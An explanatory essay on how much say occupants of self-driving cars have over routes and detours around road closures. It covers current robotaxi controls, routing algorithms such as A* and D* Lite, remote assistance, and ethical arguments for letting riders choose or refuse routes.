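# Occupant choice and override over the routes of self-driving vehicles

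## What the occupant of a self-driving car can decide today

Self-driving cars choose their own routes and change them when they meet a closed street. The passenger can see the new route on the screen but is not asked about the change. Such changes are normal, and Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market for driverless taxis, tells riders that they may notice the route changing or getting a little longer during the trip.

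A taxi passenger can usually tell the driver which way to go, but the occupant of a self-driving car mostly can't. An occupant here is someone who rides in the car without driving and isn't expected to take over. The automated driving system (the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions) picks the route, and the operator, the company that runs the cars, is responsible for how they drive. Many people already ride in such cars. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, counted about a dozen big American cities where robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are everyday technology.

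A route is the sequence of streets from start to destination, as distinct from the path a car steers within a street. A closure is a road, lane or ramp that traffic temporarily may not use because of roadworks, an emergency, flooding or a police order. A detour is the new route or temporary path a car takes because of a closure.

### Three levels of decision

In *A Critical View of Driver Behavior Models* (1985), the Dutch psychologist John Michon sorted what drivers do into three levels. Strategic decisions concern the whole trip, such as where to go and by which roads, and a driver can usually take minutes over them. Tactical decisions, such as when to change lanes or overtake and whether a gap in traffic is big enough, take seconds. Operational decisions are steering and braking, which an experienced driver does more or less automatically.

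The industry's numbered levels of automation come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines the driving task to include tactical and operational functions, but not strategic ones such as choosing destinations and waypoints. Under this definition, a car could do all of the driving while someone else chooses its route.

A closure blurs the line between tactical and strategic decisions. Moving over when cones block one lane is tactical, while finding another street when they block the whole road is strategic, even though the car must decide within a few seconds and with traffic behind it. Often the car can either follow a temporary path through the works or leave the street. Which is better depends partly on how well the system can drive the temporary path. An occupant who insists on staying on the street is therefore also choosing a manoeuvre, whether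 or not they think of it that way.

Difficulties in driving can also change the route. Waymo's examples of why a car might reroute include missing a turn, failing to get into a shared turn lane because of traffic, and avoiding a busy intersection. In the last case, the car changes its route before it reaches the difficult driving.

### The operational design domain, and two kinds of car

Where an occupant can choose to go depends on the vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the driving system. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes level 4 automation, the level of today's robotaxis, as driving without human intervention in predefined areas and conditions. Stanford CIS explains that when a trip cannot or should not continue, a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition,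 which in practice means bringing the vehicle to a stable stop.

The domain differs from the service area in the app, because a street inside the service area can still be out of bounds at certain speeds or in certain weather. The operator can also change the domain at short notice. In early November 2026, Waymo changed its domain to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, Infobae reported, so a road available one week might not have been available the next.

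What an occupant can decide also depends on who owns the car. In a robotaxi, the operator runs the fleet, sets the domain and sells a trip. A privately owned car with self-driving features usually has a steering wheel and pedals, and the person behind them is more a driver than an occupant as long as the car may hand back the driving. Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, model a car of this second kind that can switch between human driving, driver assistance, remote operation and full autonomy. Each mode has its own estimate of the traffic. At every junction, one mode gets control and picks the street it expects to give the quickest trip overall. Two modes can prefer different streets at the same junction, so changing who drives can change the route, as it does when a driver overrides a navigation system because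 they know a better way. The model is mathematical and was tested in simulation.

### A scale of powers

An occupant might hold any of several powers over a trip. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

1. **Naming the destination.** Every robotaxi service starts here, though the choice can be narrow. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, San Francisco riders without an invitation have to start at one storefront and pick from a dozen or so destinations, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.
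2. **Setting preferences.** The occupant states a general wish and the planner takes it into account. "Avoid tolls" in Google Maps is the familiar case.
3. **Choosing among routes.** The planner draws up several and the person picks one. Drivers can ask for this in Google Maps too, where Google lists "Show alternative routes" among the voice commands.
4. **Refusing a reroute.** A driver whose navigation app offers a quicker way can ignore it and carry on. A refusal in this sense rejects the proposed route without putting another in its place.
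5. **Stopping the trip.** Waymo's pull-over button does this.
6. **Imposing a route.** The owner of a Tesla can place stops along a favourite street, and the car then has to pass through them.
7. **Taking the wheel.** The same owner can simply steer.

The last two are overrides: the person's instruction replaces the vehicle's decision.

The examples for choosing and refusing come from cars with a human driver because the riding instructions of Waymo, Tesla and Zoox describe the bottom of the scale and the stop button, but hardly anything in between. The order of the scale is also somewhat rough, since someone who can stop the trip can already refuse any detour, though only by giving up the ride.

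### Before the ride

Waymo riders can preview the route and estimated dropoff time in the app before they hail a car. After they request one, a green line shows the car's route to them and a blue line shows the route to their destination. The app offers one planned route rather than a choice of several. A rider who dislikes the route to the destination can change the trip or travel another way.

Requesting freeway trips has been the closest thing to a route preference. When Waymo opened these trips to the public in November 2025, riders could register interest in the app and might then get one, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. LAist's *Waymo's autonomous taxis now offering trips on LA freeways* reported that the freeway had to be "meaningfully faster" than surface streets, and that the app would tell riders before they confirmed if their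 route had no freeway. Waymo paused freeway trips in May 2026 and began bringing them back on 29 July, again through an interest list. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) noted that even riders with access were not guaranteed a freeway route.

So the list allowed the planner to use freeways, but the planner still chose whether to use them. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo had stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets, with no date for their return, so the planner currently has no such choice to make.

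Riders of Tesla's two-seat robotaxi enter a destination inside the service area, review the fare and waiting time, and confirm, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). Riders of Apollo Go, which the Chinese company Baidu runs in Dubai, also choose a destination in an app, and their pickup point must be in a designated area, according to Emirates 24/7's *How to book an autonomous taxi for free in Dubai*.

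Naming the destination is the weakest power on the scale, but some occupants of a shared car may lack even that. The evidence is a single comment on AppleVis, a site for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices. A Zoox app user asked there for a way to see and change the destination, because a sighted companion had set it and the others didn't know where they were going.

### Once the car is moving

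Waymo describes no prompt or approval step when a car reroutes. Rerouting doesn't change the fare, because the company prices each trip on the most direct route, whatever route the car takes. The old suspicion that taxis take longer routes to raise the fare therefore doesn't apply, though a longer route still takes more of the rider's time.

Waymo plans for closures it knows about in advance across its whole fleet, and tells riders afterwards or, at best, at the same time. One notice in Waymo's *Announcements* warned Bay Area riders that roadworks on Highway 101 might send more trips along 280, and that repaving on 85 might send others onto 101. For route changes that arise mid-trip, Waymo's *Freeway routes* gives only the general reason that conditions may require the car to leave the freeway.

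InsideEVs' *Usually My Commute Is 20-30 Minutes* describes a Bay Area woman whose first Waymo ride kept to surface streets and took about an hour, at least twice as long as her normal commute. She asked on TikTok whether she had missed a way to change the route. Judging by Waymo's published controls, there was no direct way. Riders can change the destination or add up to four stops, and the app then shows a new price. Adding a stop on the right street would presumably shift the route that way, but the car would still choose its own path between stops, and Waymo offers stops for errands and dropping off friends, not for choosing a route.

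Tesla's riders can edit the destination in the app, but in one reported case neither the rider nor a support agent could change a route they both thought was wrong. In August 2026, a customer named Reggie Overton got an estimate of 66 minutes for a 2.3-mile trip. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* reports that he called support, where the representative could see a 57-minute estimate on his own screen but said he couldn't reroute the car. The group changed their destination, got out and called an Uber. This is one customer's account, and the fault looks like a software bug rather than a road closure.

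All three American companies let the rider stop the car during a trip. In a Waymo, the rider taps "Pull over" in the app or on the in-car screen, and the car looks for a safe spot unless the rider cancels, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. Support staff may call to check that everything is all right. Tesla's Cybercab has a similar button on the touchscreen and a physical Stop button on the ceiling for emergencies. If the car still doesn't stop, or the danger is immediate, the rider can pull the door lever all the way up, which ends the trip and stops the car in its lane (on a fast road it may pull over instead). In a Zoox, support staff first confirm the request over the car's audio, and the vehicle then pulls over as soon as it is safe, according to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025).

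None of these buttons lets a rider refuse a detour. The car may be well into the side street before it finds somewhere to stop, and the rider then gets out at a place they didn't choose. Waymo does have one small control that doesn't end the trip. At the dropoff point, a rider can tap "Pull ahead" to move to another spot nearby, but the car chooses the spot.

Riders cannot take over the driving in any of these vehicles. Waymo forbids riders to sit in the driver's seat or touch the driving controls and may ban those who do, and the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.

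It is less clear what passengers in China can decide today. In an early trial in Changsha, during the pandemic, Baidu's passengers picked their start and end points from close to 100 fixed options and could not change the destination during the ride, according to Gasgoo's *Baidu Apollo Robotaxi deployed in Changsha offers "considerate" riding experience*. Those cars carried a safety driver and a second staff member up front, and a rule from that period may well no longer apply in the driverless service.

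### Asking the car out loud

In Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, riders can ask Google's voice assistant Gemini to adjust the temperature, answer questions about the neighbourhood or request a pullover. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), Gemini otherwise has no control over the car's movement or routing and no access to real-time driving data, so a rider cannot use it to make the car go round by the park.

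Occupants of privately owned Teslas have more choice. Tesla North's *Tesla's New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) reported that the cars' assistant, Grok, can add, remove and reorder stops during a trip. Well-placed stops can also change which streets the car uses. Tesla's summer 2026 update added navigation that learns the owner's routine, according to Electrek, so the routine acts as a preference the owner never has to state.

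Gemini in Google Maps already takes commands to avoid tolls and show other routes, so Waymo's version is probably not limited by its ability to understand such requests. But in Google Maps, Gemini advises a driver, who will look at the street before turning into it. A Waymo rider can look too, but can act on what they see only by asking the car to pull over.

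## How a self-driving car finds a way around a closed road

When the route on a Waymo's screen changes, the car's router has searched its map again and found a route to the destination that it ranks higher. The ranking mostly favours quicker routes, but engineers can also add penalties for streets and manoeuvres they would rather the car avoided. The router may therefore rank a street lower even when an occupant is right that it is quicker.

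### The map as a graph

A router usually searches the streets as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), each with a weight. *Vehicle Remote Assistance Mode* (Wisniowski, Gross and colleagues, 2018), a General Motors patent application, describes a fairly typical version. Each node is a lane or a stretch of one, and the map stores its centre line, its boundaries and the lanes that lead in and out of it. The weight can be time or distance.

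Each node in the router's graph is a lane, because a car in the left lane can't always take an exit on the right. Wisniowski and colleagues also add a penalty to moves that may fail, such as a lane change just before a junction in heavy traffic. The router carries the penalty backwards through the graph, which steers the car away from the problem several streets earlier. This design comes from a patent application, which doesn't prove that any car uses it.

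In 1959, Edsger Dijkstra published the classic method for finding the path with the lowest total weight. The search starts at the car's own lane, with a total of zero, and lists the total for reaching each lane that follows. It takes the lane with the lowest total on the list, treats that total as final, and adds the lanes beyond it. It repeats this until the lane with the lowest total is the destination. The result is the best route as long as no weight is negative, but the search spreads in every direction, so a car heading north also examines many streets to the south.

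A*, from 1968, cuts down on this waste. For each lane *n* it computes

*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

where *g(n)* is the cost of getting from the car to *n*, and *h(n)* is an estimate of the cost from *n* to the destination. The search always continues from the lane with the lowest *f*. If *h* never overestimates, the route it finds is still the cheapest. Straight-line distance divided by the highest speed limit on the map will do, because no law-abiding car can get there sooner.

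Wisniowski and colleagues leave the choice of algorithm open. Their router runs repeatedly at a set frequency, and in some versions it keeps alternative routes as well as the best one. A car with one of those versions already has routes to choose from, whether or not they are shown to anyone on its screen.

### Searching again

If a road closes completely, the router removes its segments from the graph or gives them infinite weight, which has the same effect. If roadworks only slow traffic, the router increases the weight of the affected segments. In both cases, it then searches for a route again.

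Searching the whole map again is wasteful when only one street has changed. D* Lite, which Sven Koenig and Maxim Likhachev published in 2002, reuses most of the earlier search. It works backwards from the destination and stores the distance or travel time from each junction to the destination, because figures measured from the car would go out of date as it moved.

In a small network of one-way streets, a car at junction A can reach its destination through B (2 minutes to B, then 5 to the destination) or through C (3 minutes, then 6). D* Lite stores the shortest travel time from each junction to the destination, which is 5 minutes from B, 6 from C and 7 from A. When the street beyond B closes, the algorithm recalculates the time for each affected junction by adding the travel time to each neighbouring junction to that neighbour's stored time and taking the lowest sum. If the result differs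 from the junction's stored time, it puts the junction on a list for repair. B no longer leads anywhere, so its time becomes infinite, and A's time rises from 7 minutes to 9, by way of C. C's time hasn't changed, so the algorithm doesn't update C or any junction beyond it.

The saving tends to be largest when the closure is near the car, as it is when the car itself comes across the cones. A closure near the destination can make most of the stored costs wrong, and a fresh search may then be just as quick.

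Cars also replan within the street. *Argus* (2025), a safety framework for self-driving software, divides the ground around the car into cells and marks the blocked ones. It finds the last free point on the planned path before the obstacle and the next free point after it, then uses A* to connect the two. *RAD-LAD* (2026) points out that PDM-Closed, a strong earlier planner, scores 15 candidate paths at every step but bases them all on lines it drew at the start, even if something blocks those lines. *RAD-LAD*'s planner redraws the lines at every step and adds the neighbouring lanes. On a benchmark of hard simulated driving, these additions closed most of the gap between PDM-Closed and human drivers.

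In 2007, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge for driverless vehicles in Victorville, California. One of the three qualifying courses tested junctions and road blockages. *Caroline* (Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues, 2014) describes the Volkswagen Passat that a team from Braunschweig entered. The car's digital map combined road network files supplied for the event with what its sensors detected on the day. Many self-driving cars still work in roughly this way, and closures are hard largely because the prepared map no longer matches what the sensors detect.

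### How the car learns of a closure

Ideally the router has the closure in its data before the trip starts. American road agencies can publish planned works in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which lists the affected lanes and the dates. They can also flag whether anyone has verified the start and end times. If nobody has, the listing shows only that work is scheduled, and the road may still be open. In *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* (Robohub, 2015), the consultant Brad Templeton hoped that authorities would eventually log 99% of construction zones in advance, perhaps with transponders on the cones.

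To detect roadworks that nobody has logged, the car depends on its cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Detecting a Road Closure by a Lead Autonomous Vehicle* (Brown, Foster and Tam, 2022), a patent from the trucking company TuSimple, describes a truck that compares what it detects with the objects it expects from its map. If it detects signs, cones or vehicles that are missing from the map and fit the pattern of a closure, it treats the road as closed. Waymo says it prepares its cars for handheld signs, cones of all colours and sizes, and lane changes ahead of roadworks where the proper signs are missing.

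Interpreting a sign can be harder than detecting it. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a project that turns dashcam videos into driving simulations, gives "Road Closed" and "Burger King Closed During Construction" as examples of temporary signs. A system that reacted only to the word "closed" would mistake the second sign for a road closure and turn the car around.

A self-driving car can also learn of a closure from other vehicles. In Brown and colleagues' design, the first truck to meet a closure stops and reports it to a server, which updates the map. The server then checks each truck behind it, sending a new route to those that can still leave the road and an instruction to pull over to those that can't. Trucks still at the depot wait. Templeton expected robotaxis to share reports in much the same way, so that only the first car to reach an unreported closure would be unprepared for it. Wisniowski and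 colleagues also accept broadcast bulletins as evidence, as well as the fact that the car hasn't moved for some time.

### When the sources disagree

An agency may still list a road as closed after the crew has gone home, or a map may show a lane as open when cones now block it. Treating a closed road as open is the much worse mistake, because the car may drive in among the workers, while treating an open road as closed wastes only a few minutes. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 over repeated incursions into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It therefore seems sensible for a car to trust the cones it sees over a map that shows the road open, and to accept a closure report until it has good evidence against it.

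For a closure further off, the car can also compare expected travel times. Suppose the direct way takes 10 minutes if it's open and 22 if the car has to turn back, and a detour takes 14. If *p* is the probability that the road is closed, trying the direct way takes 10 + 12*p* minutes on average, which beats the detour only if *p* is below one third. So the car should probably take the detour if another car has just reported the closure, but perhaps not if the report is from last night. This calculation counts only time. The threshold should be much lower if the car might fail to recognise the closure when it got there.

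In Brown and colleagues' design, a truck that detects an unknown object in its lane immediately warns the trucks behind it and keeps sending sensor data to the server as it drives round the object. The server checks the data for a false alarm, then either adds the object to the map or tells the other trucks to disregard the warning. The trucks can therefore act on a report before the server verifies it, which makes sense when a needless lane change does so little harm.

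### Familiar streets, rarely driven streets and coned paths

Some detours change only the route. If the fleet drives the replacement streets every day, the car has a current map of them and the operator has plenty of records.

The graph represents a mapped street that the fleet rarely drives in the same way as a familiar one, with connected segments that have a length and a speed limit. But the fleet has had fewer chances to detect that the map is out of date, or that delivery vans block the street every morning. The router will treat the two streets as equal unless someone adds a penalty for the less familiar one.

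A temporary path through the works, marked out by cones or directed by a police officer, may not be in the graph. *Dash2Sim* describes such detours as contradicting the map and forcing the car off its expected lanes. The path might use the opposing lane. Wisniowski and colleagues mention roadworks where traffic in both directions must share one lane, perhaps with a person directing it. A search can't find such a path until the driving system or the staff add it to the graph. Because the layout is new each time, a coned path can be an unfamiliar route even on a street the fleet often drives.

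### A detour with a penalty

Suppose a closure leaves a car with three ways to go on, and the operator charges 4 minutes for unfamiliarity. The figures are invented.

| Way on | Driving time | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar main road | 15 min | 0 | 15 |
| Rarely driven street | 12 min | 4 | 16 |
| Coned path | 9 min | 4 | 13, if permitted |

The rarely driven street is 3 minutes faster than the main road, but the 4-minute penalty makes it rank as 1 minute slower. Any penalty above 3 minutes would have the same effect. The car takes the main road, and the occupant arrives 3 minutes later than they might have, probably without knowing why.

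One way to set such a penalty is to multiply the chance of getting stuck by the time that would be lost. A 10% chance of losing 40 minutes gives a penalty of 4 minutes. If further trips showed that the chance was only 5%, the penalty would drop to 2 minutes and the router would choose the street, with a total of 14. But cars gather that experience only by driving the street, and the penalty keeps them off it, so an operator may have to send test cars there. A risk of injury is harder to include than lost time because it doesn't convert neatly into minutes, and evidence that a detour is safe has to come from outside the router.

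The coned path still has the lowest total time with the penalty added. A penalty above 6 minutes would make the main road the better choice, but only in this day's traffic. If a jam stretched the main road to 30 minutes, the planner could choose the coned path again, even if it was reserved for works vehicles. No time saving justifies that, so the planner needs a permission rule as well as a penalty. The rule might require that cones, signs or an officer clearly direct ordinary traffic along the path, that the car can detect that it is clear, and that driving it falls within the operational design domain. If the path fails the rule, the planner drops it and takes the main road. Otherwise, it compares total times and chooses the coned path, at 13 minutes.

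A planner could accept an occupant's request to take the rarely driven street, since that only requires lowering a penalty, and still reject a request to drive through the cones without permission, since that would break a rule.

### Detours without a detailed map

Many self-driving systems rely on high-definition maps, which record lanes and kerbs to within centimetres. According to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), people have to annotate much of this detail by hand, and reliably detecting every local change to a road is still an open problem. The paper studies an alternative in which the car builds the map from its own sensors as it drives. The researchers couldn't obtain a reference map for one part of their campus that was under construction, so they couldn't check the accuracy of a sensor-built map there.

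Recent work is moving towards the simpler maps used for ordinary navigation. *Dash2Sim* had no detailed maps for its dashcam videos, so it took lanes from OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers, and ran existing planners on those lanes in simulation. *AutoE2E*, an open-source driving model from November 2026, still requires a detailed map, and its developers list a switch to a navigation map as future work. In a first simulated trial, the model got through five scenes without a collision but left the road in four of them within about four seconds of taking control. The trial tested one early model, so it is weak evidence of what the leading companies' cars can do.

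An ordinary navigation map already contains what a router needs to choose another street: which roads connect and roughly how long they take to drive. Finer map detail matters more for steering through lanes that have moved. A car without a detailed map might therefore handle a detour around the block well but have trouble following a path between cones.

*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general AI models could find their own way without the graph, on foot in a simulated Hong Kong. The models saw street views and a map that didn't display any computed route. When a route closed partway through, they often kept moving sensibly along the pavement while following a plan that no longer worked. The test involved walking, and the models weren't built for cars, but the result is a decent argument for keeping an explicit search that runs again whenever a road closes.

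### Asking staff for help

A car that can't work out how to handle a closure by itself can contact the operator's remote assistance staff, who answer its questions or suggest a path, usually without steering. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car meets an odd arrangement of cones and sends a question about which lane they close. The staff member sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes a car that stops, works out several options and sends them to a person to judge which is best.

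Other designs let staff change the route itself. In Wisniowski and colleagues' design, the car sends staff its planned routes and a list of road segments they can remove. The list omits the segment the car is on and any segment whose removal would leave no way to the destination. When staff remove a segment, the router chooses the new route.

In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023), staff also chose the route. At the German Aerospace Center, 34 people with engineering qualifications helped simulated vehicles from a desk with seven screens. When a road was closed, they looked at the closure through the car's cameras and picked one of several proposed routes on a touchscreen. This took them about 46 seconds on average after accepting the request, or 54 seconds while also doing a demanding memory exercise. Guiding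 a car around a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane took about 51 seconds without the exercise. The study measured speed, workload and how well people felt they understood the scene, but not whether they picked the best route.

In some designs, staff can choose among routes, which robotaxi riders mostly cannot do. Templeton had expected passengers to do much of this work. In his sketch, a passenger without a driving licence could point on the screen to the right path among those the car was considering, and remote staff would help mainly when the car was empty.

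In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Motional replied that its staff see only what the exterior sensors and cameras show and get no sound from the cabin. The person approving a detour therefore can't hear a passenger object to it. Tesla wrote that its remote operators can talk to a rider who asks for help, and can change the car's path, waypoints and destination. This seems inconsistent with what the support agent told Reggie Overton, that he couldn't reroute the car, but support agents and remote operators may do different jobs.

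In almost every case, the companies let the car decide whether to follow a suggestion. The main exception is Tesla, whose staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Motional's cars won't mount a kerb or cut across a parking lot, and they check the path again before moving in case someone has stepped into it. Motional also says its cars won't accept a manoeuvre that breaks driving rules, whereas Wisniowski and colleagues would let staff draw a new lane across a double yellow line when there is no legal way round.

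These checks catch some kinds of bad advice better than others. A car can detect a cyclist in the proposed path, but it is much less able to check advice about what a scene means, because that is what it was unsure of when it asked for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from remote staff. A car could similarly accept a wrong answer about which lane the cones close.

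There can also be too few remote staff. Waymo told Markey that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That may be enough on a normal day, since the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. But The Spokesman-Review reported that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the cars sent what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" of requests about dead traffic lights, and some stood still for longer than usual. A flood or an earthquake that closed many streets at once could have a similar effect.

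If no answer resolves the problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the operator may send people to fetch it. Hawkins (2021), in *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic*, reported a recovery that went wrong after a minivan stopped in Chandler, Arizona, because cones blocked its lane. When the roadside crew arrived, the van started to drive away, then pulled over and blocked all three lanes of the road.

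## The case for letting occupants choose and refuse routes

The case for occupant choice starts from the premise that the trip is the passenger's, so the passenger, rather than a remote staff member, should choose the way around a closed road. On this view, passengers should be able to pick from several routes and refuse a detour without giving up the ride.

The case has four premises. People have a claim to decide about their own movements. They have reasons the planner doesn't know for preferring one street to another. The operator may want something different from what they want. And taxi passengers can already tell the driver which way to go. A group of European experts and the ethicist Fabio Fossa come closest to this position, but neither demands a full right to choose and refuse routes.

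### A claim over one's own movements

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), written by fourteen independent experts advising the European Commission, makes personal autonomy one of its eight guiding principles. Under this principle, vehicles should protect and promote people's "capacity to decide about their movements", which includes protecting them from unreasonable limits on where they can go and from hidden or aggressive marketing.

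The group also asks for user empowerment in "choosing routes", but the phrase comes from a recommendation about warning people when a car takes them through places that collect data on them. The group wants researchers to find out which screens and notifications would best help users set preferences, choose routes and negotiate terms. It lists alternate routes among the privacy rights that people should hear about, alongside opting out and deleting data, but doesn't explain how anyone would exercise such a right. These are the experts' own views, not the Commission's.

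*Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* (Fossa, 2024) gives a reason to extend people's claim over their movements beyond the destination, which riders already name, to the route. Drivers may trust a navigation app too much, but they can still turn left when it recommends right. A self-driving car works out the route and then drives it, so the person has no chance to ignore the advice.

Fossa points out that people can have serious reasons for avoiding a road, and so doubts a 2021 argument by Alan Rubel and colleagues. As Fossa reports it, they claimed that route planning software doesn't affect significant parts of a person's life, and that any restriction comes with a much larger gain in freedom.

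### Testing a detour for autonomy

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, offers a test of whether software reduces a person's autonomy, based on three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Autonomous people have the rationality to choose suitable means to their ends, have an adequate range of options, and are independent, meaning largely free from interference, coercion and manipulation. Each condition comes in degrees, and more of each means more autonomy, up to a point. Danaher also sat on the European expert group, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

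Suppose a woman is riding home at night when the police close the main road, and the car turns into an unlit street behind some warehouses.

The detour hardly affects her rationality, since she can still work out how to get home. Danaher expects such tools to do little damage to rationality, and Fossa thinks they may even help it, because a planner with data on jams and closed streets can be better than she is at carrying out her intention to get home quickly. But she needs to see where the detour goes to judge whether it suits her.

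A passenger whose car takes a detour mid-trip has fewer options than she had before the trip, when she could look at the route and decide not to take the car. She can accept the detour, change her destination or get out on a dark street. Danaher worries that Google Maps sometimes highlights one route so strongly that people see no real alternative, and he regards software that acts for the user as a more extreme case. But he also notes that too many options can leave people unable to decide, so two or three routes would probably be enough for her.

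The detour does worst on independence, because the operator has changed her route without asking and can do so again whenever it likes. Danaher draws on a school of political philosophy which holds that such power can make a person less free even if nobody abuses it. He borrows the term "micro-domination" from Tom O'Shea, who applied it to disabled people who depend on others to decide when they get up, eat or go out. Each decision is too small to take to court, but together they greatly affect a person's life. Danaher's examples of small decisions that people hand to software include which route to drive.

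Micro-domination seems too strong a word for what happens to someone who takes a robotaxi once a month. It fits better for a person who cannot drive and depends on these cars for every journey, although that person may also gain the most freedom from them.

Danaher thinks mixed results like this one call for judgement, and he has no formula for them. But his test helps separate two powers occupants might want. A choice of routes would give the woman more options, while a right to refuse the warehouse street would restore some of her independence, even if the operator still planned every route.

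### Reasons the planner doesn't know

The planner's penalties may leave out something that matters to an occupant. Suppose the warehouse street takes 12 minutes and the next-best route takes 15, but the occupant would spend 10 extra minutes to avoid that street. With that 10-minute penalty added, the warehouse street is equivalent to a 22-minute trip for her, so the planner has picked the worse route even though its arithmetic is right.

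Fossa gives the example of a user who doesn't want to go through a neighbourhood she considers unsafe. Similarly, a person who believes another car is following them may want busy, well-lit streets. A person who feels sick may want to avoid speed bumps, or a long tunnel where the car can't pull over. Someone who has left a violent partner may need to stay away from one address, and may not want to give that address to a taxi company.

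Bonnefon and colleagues describe how detours could easily compromise privacy. A car may switch routes without consulting the user and pass through places that collect personal data, and the user may never find out. A right to refuse wouldn't help much unless people knew which streets collected data. Fossa similarly argues that users could set a preference to avoid monitored roads only if reliable public information about those roads existed.

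Riders may also find it hard to abandon a trip. In discussing consent to data terms, Bonnefon and colleagues mention users who are short of time, travelling at odd hours, in an unsafe area or without another way to get home. A road closure at night could put a rider in all four situations at once, and a stop button would then be a poor substitute for another route.

Riders may avoid a street for bad reasons, such as thinking a neighbourhood is unsafe only because of who lives there. People who drive themselves can already do this, so it isn't much of an argument against giving occupants the same freedom. But it is a reason not to let the planner learn from their refusals, because it might then steer other riders away from the neighbourhood too. Bonnefon and colleagues already worry that biased data could affect routes in this way.

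### When the operator wants something else

Fossa imagines a company that combines route planning with targeted advertising, so that likely customers ride past particular shops and restaurants. Some riders might not mind, but he thinks doing this without their explicit consent would violate Danaher's independence condition. He gives no example of a company doing it. New York City already regulates a similar problem with human drivers, who face a $50 fine if they recommend goods or services to passengers without the taxi regulator's approval, except those of their own base.

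Conflicts over fleet efficiency seem more likely. When a car is stranded, the operator has to send a recovery crew and may get bad publicity, so it has good reason to put a high penalty on streets where cars sometimes get stuck. A passenger who is late for a flight might prefer to take the chance. The operator might also want fresh data on a rarely driven street, while the passenger would rather stay on the main road. Waymo's prices don't change with detours, but that doesn't remove either conflict.

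Regulators could deal with some of this without giving occupants any choice by banning routing for advertising, which would also protect riders who never look at the map. But to enforce the ban, someone would have to work out why the car took a given street, while a rider can refuse an unwanted detour without knowing the reason for it.

### What taxi passengers can already demand

In New York City, drivers of yellow taxis and pre-booked cars must follow "all reasonable and lawful routing requests" from a passenger, or take the shortest reasonable route if the passenger makes none. The fine for breaking this rule is $100 for a driver who pleads guilty before a hearing and $150 for one found guilty at a hearing. Passengers can also change the destination or end the ride early, unless this is impossible or unsafe. NYC TLC's *Yellow Taxi Passenger Bill of Rights* includes the right to the most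 direct route or the route of the rider's choice, but the city's list of rights for pre-booked liveries leaves out the right to direct the route.

Some British councils give passengers similar rights. According to Lichfield District Council's *Your rights as a passenger*, a driver must comply with any instructions the passenger gives, "such as the route". Braintree District Council's *Your rights as a passenger* promises the shortest possible route unless the passenger asks for a different one. A taxi byelaw that Cheltenham Borough Council (2011) reviewed makes the shortest available route the default unless the hirer directs otherwise.

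These rules are probably the best evidence that the demand is reasonable. New York evidently thought a passenger's choice of route important enough to fine drivers who ignore it. But the rules don't show how well the right would work without a driver who can hear the request, look down the street and explain why it's a bad idea.

### Choosing the streets without driving

Some demands for control concern driving the car rather than choosing its route. Consumer Watchdog (2016), an American campaign group, called on the federal road safety agency to require a steering wheel, brake and accelerator in self-driving cars so that a human driver could take over. The group was worried that cars would fail to detect pedestrians or low branches. It cited figures, now about a decade old, from Google's report on 424,331 miles of testing, in which the human driver took over 341 times. In 272 of those cases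 the technology had failed, and in the other 69 the driver felt a need to step in.

Wanting to choose a car's route is separate from wanting to be able to drive it. An occupant who is blind, drunk or too young to drive may still have a good reason to avoid a street, and taxi passengers don't need a driving licence to tell the driver which way to go. Someone else might want a steering wheel for emergencies but be happy to let the car choose the streets. So the case for letting occupants choose routes doesn't depend on people being better drivers than the system.

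Among other things, Consumer Watchdog wanted the agency to ask Google whether it would promise to use the car's data only for navigating, a question that comes close to the worry about advertising.

### Freedom from having to choose

Automated routing also gives people freedom, as Fossa stresses. Occupants can spend the trip on whatever matters to them. They can go to unfamiliar places, such as a hospital, without worrying about a wrong turn, which may give them the confidence to travel more widely. A car that prompted them to decide at every road closure would take away some of that freedom.

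Instead of asking, the car could take the detour by default, show it on the screen and let the occupant object. Danaher says that software that chooses for us sometimes leaves us a veto, "if we are lucky". A passenger who is asleep or reading would lose nothing by having a veto.

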